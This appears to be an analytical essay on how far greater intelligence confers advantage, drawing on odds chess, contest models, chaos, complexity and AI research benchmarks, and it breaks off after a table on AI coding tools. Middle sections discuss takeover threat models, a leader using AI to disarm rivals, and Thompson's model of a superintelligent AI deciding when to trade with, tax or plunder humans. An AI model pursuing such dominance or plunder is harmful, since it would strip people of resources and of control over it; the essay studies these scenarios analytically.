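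Comparing chimpanzees with one another could not have revealed what changed between chimpanzees and people. If a biologist had studied only chimpanzees, millions of years ago, and found that the cleverest ones gathered slightly more fruit than the others, extending that trend would never have predicted farming, let alone oil wells.

Human data can't show whether the returns to intelligence flatten or stay high above the human range. The jump from ape to human happened only once, and it came with language, cooking and hands free to carry things, so nobody can say how much of the gain would recur with a second increase in intelligence.

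Barak and Edelman think it may not repeat at all, for a reason from computer science. Simple computing devices differ in which problems they can solve, but above a certain threshold, every computer can run any program that any other can, given enough time and memory. They suggest that humans crossed a similar threshold and are now limited more by society's total resources than by the power of a single brain. An AI system would then speed things up without being superior to people in the way that people are superior to apes.

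The comparison leaves out time, which often determines who gets a resource. A person with a pencil, enough paper and the instructions could carry out any step of a modern chess program, but would die long before working out the first move.

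## How far does greater capability go against a rival?

In any contest, an agent's advantage depends on the rules, the time available and what each side starts with, as well as on how well each side thinks. Someone working out chess moves with a pencil would lose a game played with a clock because they would run out of time. A better reasoner has no advantage in a coin toss, and in noughts and crosses has one only until the other player learns how to force a draw.

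### What an Elo rating hides

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In the Elo rating system, a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. The formula doesn't separate wins from draws, so a score of 0.91 could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins, 18 draws and no losses. The difference matters to an agent that can't survive a single defeat.

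The formula also treats skill as a single quantity. If A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 above C, then A must be 400 above C, so results can't run in a circle as they do in rock-paper-scissors. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, cite the video game StarCraft II as a real game where results are partly circular. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, prove that in such games a player's rating depends on whom they play. Someone who always plays rock would get a high rating in a club full of scissors players and a low one in a club full of paper players.

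Elo ratings can mislead even when no players beat each other in a cycle. Suppose Dora beats both Erik and Finn 55% of the time, while Erik beats Finn 95% of the time. If all three play each other equally often, Elo ranks Erik first because he collects the most points, although Dora is more likely than not to beat him. Bertrand and colleagues show that this happens whenever the best player wins narrowly and the second-best beats everyone else by a wide margin.

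A complicated game leaves room for a much bigger lead than a simple one. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 programs to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide. Over most of the range of training computation, a tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two-thirds of its games. The gains stopped once a program played perfectly. The gap between random and perfect play was wider on larger boards, so a program could get further ahead of a weaker opponent on them.

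### Chess without a knight or a queen

The best chess programs beat every human from an equal start, so we need handicap games to measure how large their advantage is. If a program starts without a knight and still scores half the points against some group of players, its extra skill is worth about a knight against that group.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess program with versions that specialize in games they start at a disadvantage. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that a missing knight is worth about 3 pawns at the start of a game, a missing rook about 4 and a missing queen about 8. Other results come from the project's articles *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the handicap versions, reported the rest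 in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) and in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

| Leela starts without | Human opponent | Time for each player | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | David Navara, March 2024 | Fast games | 30% of 10 |
| A knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Fast games | 68% of 14 |
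| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 83% of 18 |
| A knight | Fabiano Caruana, world number 2 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 94% of 9 |
| A knight | Joel Benjamin, rated 2473 | 60 minutes + 30 seconds | 44% of 8 |
| A rook | Top-50 grandmasters, average rating 2714 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 75% of 59 |
| A rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds | 71% of 31 |
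| A queen (the human gives up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 in fast chess | 3 minutes + 1 second | 41% of 34 |
| A queen | Players above 3000 on the website Lichess | 1 minute | 81% of 446 |

The ratings are from the international chess federation, except in the last row, which uses the website's own, much higher scale. A grandmaster needs to have reached a federation rating of 2500.

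Navara and Liang had almost identical ratings, and each got an extra knight against Leela. In the nine months between their matches, Leela's developers gave it a neural network trained for handicap games. Leela went from losing clearly to winning clearly because its greater skill now made up for the missing knight.

More time to think can also make up for less skill. When Leela started without a rook, it performed like a player rated 2909 in three-minute games and like one rated 2321 in ninety-minute games. Leela moved at fast-chess speed in both, so most of the difference came from the extra time its opponents had to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in long games against Leela, a player rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. With an extra queen, the best players come out ahead if they get one more second per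 move or one more minute per game.

These results depend on human mistakes, because no amount of skill would make up for a missing queen against a perfect player. Every player who won at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97% by Lichess's measure, and some who scored 90–92% lost. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something.

An agent that starts behind needs to understand its rival's weaknesses. An ordinary chess program chooses its moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, tested a program of this kind that started without its queen against a fixed opponent. It won 35% of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. More search made it worse because it prepared for stronger replies than its opponent actually made. Joshi then changed the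 program to stop refining its predictions of the opponent's replies after a set amount of search, so that they still allowed for mistakes. This version won 58% of its games with 800 positions and 82% with 20,000. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler similarly observed that, in odds games, creating and keeping tension matters much more than playing the best moves.

Most of the evidence comes from people who work on the program, and many of the games were casual, with little at stake for the humans. The Jerusalem event was stricter, with prize money and precautions against cheating. Arbital's suggestion that a superhuman player could win from far behind is clearly right about chess, at least in fast games. But chess suits skilled agents unusually well, because both players can see the whole board and the weaker one can't get more pieces or recruit allies.

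### How much does effort decide?

Outside board games, rivals usually choose how much to spend. In 1980 the economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model for such contests. One side has resources x and uses them with effectiveness a, and the other has resources y and effectiveness b. The first side wins with probability:

P = (ax)^r / ((ax)^r + (by)^r)

The exponent r describes how far effort decides the result. If r is 0, the contest is a coin toss, and if r is very large, the side with more effective resources almost always wins. Here is how often a side wins if it is three times as effective as its rival:

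| r | Equal resources | Rival has ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 35% |
| 1 | 75% | 23% |
| 2 | 90% | 8% |

A higher r makes the contest depend less on luck, which favours the side with the larger product of effectiveness and resources. A threefold edge in effectiveness exactly makes up for a threefold shortage of resources at any r. If the shortage is tenfold, the cleverer side is behind and would prefer a lower r.

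Elo's formula has the same shape. If a player's strength is 10^(rating/400), a 400-point lead means ten times the strength, and a player's expected score is their strength divided by the two players' combined strength. Jones's figure of 500 points for each tenfold increase in computation corresponds to an r of 1.25. At that value, a player with twice the computation of their opponent wins 70% of games, close to the two-thirds that Jones gives as a rule of thumb.

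The size of the advantage depends on where effectiveness enters the formula. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) puts it outside the power, as a × x^r. An agent three times as effective as its rival then wins 75% of the time at any r when their resources are equal. To even the odds, the rival needs nine times the agent's resources at an r of 0.5, three times at 1 and about 1.7 times at 2. In a lawsuit, a lawyer who gets three times as much out of each hour of research fits Tullock's version above, while a client whose case is three times as strong, however many hours the lawyers work, fits the 2024 paper's version.

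In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Jack Hirshleifer asked whether success in contests such as wars, lawsuits and sibling rivalry depends on the ratio of the two sides' efforts or on the difference between them. If only the difference counts, an army of 2,000 has the same advantage over one of 1,000 as an army of 102,000 has over one of 101,000. If the ratio counts, the larger army in the second case has almost no advantage. Chess seems closer to the ratio version. Kaufman explains that Leela avoids even exchanges of pieces because it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4, though the deficit is one unit in both cases.

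Both sides also spend resources on the contest, so the winner gains less than the full prize. Suppose two equally effective rivals compete for a prize of 100 with r = 1, and each spends the amount that is best for it given what the other spends. Each spends 25, wins half the time and gains 25 on average. If one of them becomes three times as effective, each spends 18.75. The stronger one then gains 56.25 on average and the weaker one 6.25, and together they still spend 37.5. Both would do better to split the prize without fighting, for instance with 75 for the stronger side and 25 for the weaker.

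This reason to make a deal weakens as the gap grows. If one side is 100 times as effective, each spends about 1, and the stronger side wins 99% of the time. It gains about 98 on average by fighting, so a peaceful settlement could gain it at most about 2 more, and it has no reason to offer the weaker side more than that.

### Do leads grow or shrink?

A lead grows if the leader can reinvest its winnings at a higher rate than its rival. If two companies start out equal, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 5%, the first will have about ten times the resources of the second after 50 years. In a contest with r = 1, it would then win 91% of the time, about as often as a chess player rated 400 points above their opponent.

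Copying can help a weaker rival catch up. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in 2017 by playing tens of millions of games against itself, which Joshi estimates cost tens of millions of dollars. Leela began as an open-source program built on the same method. A follower can also save money by waiting. If AI algorithms keep improving as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, a company with access to the new ones could match last year's leader with about a sixth of the computation. People learn from stronger opponents too. Xiong, the only player to come out ahead against the queen-for-knight version in more than 400 slower games, said that his many earlier one-minute games against the queen-odds version had helped.

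Suppose reinvestment adds 30% of the current lead each year and copying removes 20%. The lead then grows by 10% a year and doubles in a little over seven years. If the percentages are swapped, the lead halves in under seven years. A small change in either rate can therefore decide whether an early leader pulls away or gets caught. Secrecy slows copying, while published research and employees who change jobs speed it up. A ceiling on performance also helps the follower, since a Hex program that already plays perfectly can't improve any further while others catch up.

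### Could one agent overcome everyone?

A decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case of a growing lead. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, use the name "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will get one. They describe the reasoning without endorsing it:

1. AI systems take over most AI research. The speed of progress then depends mainly on how good the best existing systems are, so the leader improves fastest and the gap widens.
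2. The leader uses its systems to develop new weapons and defences. Examples include drone swarms, cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating, and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.
3. The leader disarms its rivals at little cost to itself, or threatens to, and shuts down their AI programmes.

In the sum above, step 1 makes reinvestment much faster than copying. Steps 2 and 3 then require a contest that effectiveness almost entirely decides. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of only months could be enough, since progress in that time might separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones. Odds chess gives this view some support, because a much stronger player can overcome a large material disadvantage within a few minutes.

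People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to take over many human tasks but not to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. The need for experiments, factories and access to the physical world might slow the leader at every step. The leader would also need to be far more reliable than a chess champion. An agent that wins 90% of its contests has only a 35% chance of beating ten rivals in a row. Disarming a country with 1,000 nuclear warheads is harder still, since destroying 99% of them leaves ten. To win 99.9% of the time with equal resources, an agent would have to be 999 times as effective as its rival if r is 1, and about 32 times as effective if r is 2.

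Neither figure is impossible for an agent whose research is far ahead. Even a brief lead could be enough if the leader used it to stop everyone else's research, because nobody could then catch up. Whether this could happen depends mostly on how quickly the lead grows and whether rivals notice in time. Rivals who notice have a reason to act early, and Aschenbrenner himself worries about last-ditch military attempts at sabotage. The dominance doctrine also assumes that the people who build such a system can control it, since otherwise the system would hold the advantage instead of them.

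### When an advantage backfires

One strategy paper that Amadori and colleagues cite compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But besides Spanish weapons, Hernán Cortés had help from smallpox, which killed many of the defenders, and from tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other rivals of the Aztecs. The Aztecs had been the strongest power in the region, which gave their neighbours a reason to unite against them.

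Tullock's formula extends to several contestants if each one's strength is its resources times its effectiveness, raised to the power r, and its chance of winning is its share of the total strength. Suppose five agents have equal resources and one is three times as effective as each of the others. If r is 2 and all five fight separately, the strong agent wins 9/13, or 69%, of the time. If the other four pool their resources, it wins only 9/25, or 36%. If r is 1, the strong agent wins 43% of the time whether or not the others pool. A coalition therefore helps the weaker agents more when r is higher, which is also when being more effective than each rival gives a larger advantage.

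Coalitions can be hard to hold together, since each member would prefer the others to do the fighting. A clever opponent can also bribe one of the members. If the strong agent in the example gets one of the four to change sides, its chance of winning at r = 2 rises from 36% to 64%.

Knowing more than others can also harm an agent because of how they react, as Hirshleifer showed in 1971. The effect is easiest to see with insurance. Suppose two farmers live in neighbouring valleys, and each year it rains in one valley or the other with equal chances. The farmer who gets rain harvests 100 sacks of grain and the other gets nothing. The first sacks matter most because they prevent hunger, so let each farmer's utility be the square root of the number of sacks. If they agree in advance to share, each gets 50 sacks for certain, with a utility of about 7.1. Without the agreement, each has an even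 chance of 100 sacks or none, for an expected utility of 5.

Now suppose one farmer buys a perfect weather forecast before they make the agreement. She will want to share only if her own valley will be dry. Her neighbour knows this, so he takes any offer to share as a sign that he will have a good harvest, and turns it down. The forecast therefore lowers her expected utility from 7.1 to 5.

If the neighbour doesn't know about the forecast, she can share in a dry year and refuse in a wet one, for an expected utility of about 8.5. The forecast raises her expected utility by 1.5 if it is secret, but lowers it by 2.1 if it isn't. She could avoid the loss by signing the agreement before she looks at the forecast, or by proving that she hasn't seen one. A more capable agent may have trouble proving that it lacks such information. If people know that an agent can predict them or find out things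 they can't, they have a reason to refuse offers from it that they would have accepted from an equal.

### When would a stronger agent trade, and when would it steal?

People who can't defeat a stronger agent may still influence it by refusing to cooperate. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) models a superintelligent AI that wants to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. To make them it needs zinc, which humans own. Thompson first assumes that people can punish theft, then weakens their position step by step.

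| People's position | What the AI does | Condition | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Trades | Punishing costs people less than the theft would | Steals |
| They can't punish, but can move to a rival AI | Takes a limited share | It is patient enough | Takes everything, and people leave |
| They can't punish or leave, but produce less if robbed | Taxes them | It is patient enough | Takes everything, and output falls |
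| The AI has only one chance to deal with them | Pays in advance | It is patient enough | Ignores them |

In the first case, the punishment also has to be bad enough that the AI would rather have traded. In the second and third cases, the AI never buys anything, because taking a moderate share is always better for it. It limits how much it takes only to protect its future income.

The second and third cases have the same condition. Suppose the AI gets S by taking everything this year and s in each later year. If it takes a moderate share instead, it gets T every year. Its patience is δ, the value it places today on one unit of income next year, so a δ of 0.9 means that next year's zinc is worth 90% as much as this year's. The AI takes the moderate share if:

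δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the AI gives up this year by holding back, and the left side is the discounted cost of reduced output if it doesn't. With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI holds back if δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that designing AI systems to care only about the short term, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more likely to plunder.

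In the last case, the AI will never deal with these people again, so the threat of lower output next year doesn't deter it from stealing. People can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live on, which leaves almost nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay first. People then deliver, because otherwise the AI will take back what it can. If the AI would rather not wait for the zinc, it looks elsewhere, and people stay poor but keep what they have.

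Thompson concludes that complete plunder requires punishment, escape and patience all to fail at once. That follows from the model's assumptions, but it depends heavily on the assumption that T is greater than s, meaning that the AI always gets more in the long run from productive people than from whatever is left after it has robbed them. If the AI could use the land and energy it had seized to produce 50 a year by itself, the condition would require δ to be at least 60/50, or 1.2. Since δ is always below 1, even the most patient AI would take everything.

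Thompson's defence is comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at mining zinc and still leave the mining to them, because its computing power has more valuable uses. Comparative advantage explains why two parties gain from trading if each keeps its own resources, but it doesn't show that the stronger party gains by letting the weaker one keep them. For example, most farmers stopped feeding horses after tractors arrived, even though horses could still pull ploughs.

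AIs may also act less patiently than Thompson expects. Suppose an AI cares about next year as much as this one but has a 40% chance each year of losing its territory to a rival. Next year's income is then worth at most 60% as much to it as this year's, which is below the 67% in the example, so it would take everything while it could. The rivals that give people somewhere to go in the second case can therefore also give each AI a reason to take what it can.

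Even when the model's conditions hold, the outcomes differ greatly for the people involved. In the third case they survive, and the AI may provide healthcare and education if that raises output. But the AI would rule them and decide how much they keep, and they could never remove it.

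## What limits what intelligence can achieve?

Even an agent with no rivals left would have to wait for crops to grow and experiments to finish. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, as economists ask what one more worker or field would add. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) quotes his comparison with an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes.

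Amodei's essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, names five factors that could limit an agent when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the unpredictability of some complex systems, constraints from people, and the laws of physics. He expects them to matter most at first, and less as intelligent agents find ways around some of them.

### How far ahead can anyone predict?

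Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that no agent could do much better than people at two kinds of task. Some tasks, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly. Others, like predicting a chaotic system far ahead, are so hard that no agent could do them well.

A system is chaotic if small errors in what you know about it grow exponentially. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and subtract 1 if the result is 1 or more. Then do the same to the new number, and so on. Suppose the number starts at 0.300 but a forecaster measures it as 0.301:

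| Step | True number | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.204 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.056 | 0.744 |

The forecaster knows the rule exactly and makes no arithmetical mistakes, but the forecast is useless by step 8. If the error starts at e and doubles every step, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of E, the forecast is good for:

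log₂(E/e) steps

If the error in a forecast doubles at each step, a starting error of 0.001 reaches a tolerance of 0.1 in between six and seven steps. A forecaster with instruments a thousand times more precise can predict about ten more steps, and one with instruments a million times more precise can predict about twenty more. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns.

Weather is the best-known real case. Heninger and Johnson put the limit on forecasting it at about ten days, after which a simulation does worse than a guess based on the historical climate. Better instruments can't extend such limits indefinitely, because quantum physics leaves some uncertainty in the position and motion of every atom, and chaos can magnify that uncertainty until it affects things people can see.

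Some facts about chaotic systems remain predictable. From almost any starting point, the number in the example is above 0.5 half the time, so a casino could take bets on it and make a steady profit. But Heninger and Johnson note that in some systems even the averages drift unpredictably. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which might make people harder to manipulate. Single neurons can behave chaotically, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny uncertainties.

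### Steering instead of predicting

LessWrong commenters on the essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that agents mostly deal with chaos without predicting it. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, so they build roofs. A good pinball player keeps the ball where they can still control it.

Feedback also works on the doubling rule. Suppose an agent wants to keep a number on the repeating cycle 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6. At each step, it measures the number to within 0.001 and nudges it back towards the cycle. The number is then at most 0.001 off, which the next doubling increases to at most 0.002. Allowing for measurement error, the agent never needs a nudge of more than 0.003. It can say roughly where this number will be in a million steps, although it couldn't predict an undisturbed number ten steps ahead. Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, makes the same point by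 quoting "All processes that are unstable we shall control," a remark that the physicist Freeman Dyson attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann.

Steering avoids the limit on prediction, but it requires constant access. If the agent stops watching, it loses track of the number within about nine steps. Another commenter pointed out that people or machines with faster feedback could cancel the agent's nudges, and would need much less intelligence to do it.

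People can be manipulated even when they are unpredictable, as one reader objected. Ordinary people manipulate each other all the time, and a fraudster who emails a million strangers doesn't need to know which of them will reply.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits but argues that this doesn't mean humans are near them. He describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot and too quiet for a fire of that size, so the lieutenant ordered everyone out. Just afterward, the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. A novice could have felt the same heat without realizing that it was unusual.

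Sotala also cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau. Weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters become good at their jobs, while parole officers, stockbrokers and clinical psychologists do badly. Forecasters deal with a chaotic system, but they make the same kind of prediction every day and soon find out whether it was right. Poor human performance may therefore be due more to poor feedback than to any limit on what could be predicted. A more intelligent agent with equally poor feedback might still struggle, unless it could learn more from each case.

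### Do hard computing problems block a better reasoner?

Some problems are easy to state but take an enormous amount of computation to solve. The standard example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With 10 cities there are 181,440 routes to compare. With 25 there are about 3 × 10²³, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 10 million years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only two more cities in the same time.

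The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI can't improve itself rapidly. Suppose the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can do twice as much design work, but that is only enough to design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. This successor would be only about 70% as intelligent as the AI that designed it.

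Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that this AI could copy itself and get a successor 100% as intelligent. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, and the AI could go further with more. Gwern gives several reasons why hardness results rarely limit what an agent can do in practice.

Most of these results concern the worst case, an exact answer, or both. Researchers can solve large travelling salesman problems without checking every route. They have solved one with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05% of the shortest possible length, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

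An agent can also change the problem to make it easier. For example, a warehouse robot that is bad at recognizing its surroundings can follow barcodes on the floor. Complexity theory also ignores how fast a particular machine is, so even when the work a problem requires grows exponentially for two agents, one can finish a given job a thousand times sooner than the other.

Even a small improvement can be valuable. Suppose a delivery company has revenue of 100 and costs of 97, and better routes save it 1.5. Its costs fall by less than 2%, but its profit rises by half. Gwern makes a similar point about brains. A cat has about 760 million neurons and a person about 86 billion, and each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. But people have been to the moon, and cats have not. (Gwern's essay includes a debate between two worms, one of whom is sure that a worm with a thousand neurons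 would gain almost nothing, because finding the best way through a maze is exponentially hard.)

Hardness is a more serious obstacle in cryptography, because designers look for problems that are hard in nearly every case and a nearly correct key is useless. But attackers can avoid having to solve these problems. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described how the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the post, tapped cables and stole keys.

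Gwern's argument refutes the claim that hard problems must keep the returns to intelligence small, but it doesn't show that the returns are large. He acknowledges that establishing that they are would take a detailed analysis of how computing power improves performance on real tasks, and what that performance then achieves.

### How much time can better guesses save?

An agent that wants a new battery or drug has to test its ideas, and a test can take months however clever the agent is. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models how much time better reasoning would save. An agent faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are productive, and tests them one at a time. An agent with skill h picks the best hypothesis with probability h. Otherwise it picks at random, and still has a chance r of choosing a productive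 one. Each test therefore succeeds with probability:

h + (1 − h)r

A less skilled agent with skill l succeeds with probability l + (1 − l)r. If their tests take equally long, the first agent is faster by a factor of:

(h + (1 − h)r) / (l + (1 − l)r)

The table compares an agent of skill 0.9 with one of skill 0.1:

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Tests per success, skill 0.9 | Tests per success, skill 0.1 | Speed-up |
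|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.05 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| 1% | 1.11 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| 0.1% | 1.11 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

As productive hypotheses become rarer, random picks almost never work, and the speed-up approaches 0.9/0.1, or 9. It never exceeds 9, however hard the problem is.

Luuk also ran simulations in which agents searched through 100 real hypotheses, mixed in most cases with decoys that never helped. An agent could test some hypotheses only after it had confirmed others, as a chemist needs to make a compound before studying its effects. Each test took 1 unit of time in the fast setting and 100 in the slow one. In some runs, ten important steps also needed approval, which made those tests take 20 times as long in the fast setting and 5 times as long in the slow one. The times below show how long the agent took to make its last useful discovery, averaged over 100 runs.

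| Setting | Time, skill 0.1 | Time, skill 0.9 | Time, skill 1 | Speed-up from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% known at the start, no decoys, fast tests | 22 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| 70% known, 3 decoys per real hypothesis, fast tests | 98 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| 10% known, 9 decoys, fast tests | 90 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| The same, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| 10% known, 9 decoys, slow tests | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
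| The same, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Adding decoys to the first setting hardly slows the skilled agent, but it more than quadruples the other agent's time. A large speed-up can therefore result merely from the weaker agent wasting many tests. When tests are slow, even a perfectly skilled agent needs 902 units of time, because it must confirm about nine discoveries one after another. If a unit is a day, that is about two and a half years.

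### Is the ceiling real?

The ceiling of 9 depends on which agents are compared. The ceiling is 100 against an agent of skill 0.009, and the simulated speed-up with slow tests was 55. There is no fixed ceiling against an agent that can only pick at random. If one hypothesis in a thousand is productive, the agent of skill 0.9 is 900 times as fast as the random one. A skill of 0.1 is also unrealistically high for some real searches. Luuk cites an estimate of 10³³ possible drug-like molecules, and a chemist could not realistically pick the best of them one time in ten.

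Luuk's scale also stops at 1, where the agent always picks the available hypothesis with the largest immediate benefit. An agent of skill 1 was only 1.02 to 1.12 times as fast as one of skill 0.9, which Luuk takes as a sign that further sophistication would add little. But the small gain follows largely from the scale, since an agent that already picks the best hypothesis nine times in ten can't improve much by picking it every time. The scale leaves out other ways to improve, such as forming a theory that makes some tests unnecessary, or starting with a test that has little immediate benefit because it will lead to better ones. Luuk replies that theories still need testing, as with the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but detected only in 2012. He accepts mathematics as an exception.

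Each test in the model also answers yes or no about a single hypothesis. Suppose one of 1,000 blood samples is infected. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. An agent that mixes half the samples together and tests the mixture learns which half contains the infected one, and it can find the sample in ten tests by repeating this on the remaining half. Luuk argues that his ceiling already allows for more informative tests, because a perfect guesser would need only one. That is true, but an agent can design an informative experiment without being able to guess which sample is infected, and the model doesn't measure that skill.

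The most important assumption is that intelligence can't reduce the time or resources a test takes. Suppose the agent in the slow setting first spends 200 units developing a method that cuts each test from 100 units to 10. Nine discoveries then take 200 + 90 = 290 units instead of about 900. This is 30 times as fast as the agent of skill 0.1, far above the supposed ceiling of 9. A method that took 1,000 units to develop wouldn't be worthwhile for nine tests, but it might be for ninety.

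Luuk says the model's strongest structural assumption is that testing time is fixed. He points out that a new method needs testing too, but concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out. How much this matters depends on the field. A drug trial may have to follow patients for five years unless someone finds an early sign that reliably predicts the result. Software tests can take seconds, and Luuk accepts that a skilled agent could progress very quickly in that field.

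### AI systems that choose experiments

AI research is a good place to look for this kind of advantage because the experiments run on computers, so the resources they use are easy to measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist adversarial prompts. Each model or expert chose the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same AI agent wrote the code for everyone. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

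The researchers took the best expert attempt at each task and compared how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed roughly 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. For that trend to continue, models must do more than pick the right hypothesis more often. By Luuk's formula, if one in ten of an expert's experiments is productive, an agent that never picked an unproductive one would be only ten times as fast as the expert. On the current trend, models would reach that level in a little over six months. But Jaffe and Sherburn count hours of chip time instead of experiments,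 so a researcher also gains by designing smaller experiments or stopping a hopeless one early, both of which Luuk's model excludes.

The best models now reach a good result sooner, but their final scores have improved much more slowly than their speed. Those scores have doubled relative to the experts' scores about every 15 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration.

Experts were also better at telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the literature in the 540 AI submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions.

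More thinking may partly replace experiments, since a researcher who could predict a result exactly wouldn't need to run the experiment. When researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, it used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently and cost 53% more, but the interval for the efficiency estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. In a separate test on 1,173 experiments, the best models' predictions were about halfway between the accuracy of guessing that the score would stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

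These tasks favor a researcher who is good at choosing experiments, because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and always shows how well each attempt did on practice data. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. However, the experts still had the scores, and four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Much real research has no clear score, and some of it needs thousands of chips or years of observation.

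Amodei expects AI to help build more powerful AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because intelligence has diminishing returns. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that Amodei seems to assume, without argument, that AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest people for years. The limits on prediction and testing slow an agent down, but they aren't specific to the level of the best humans, so they don't explain why AI would stop there.

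### From more code to more software

An agent's work is often one step in a longer process, and speeding up that step helps only until the others hold it back. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured this for more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

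| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

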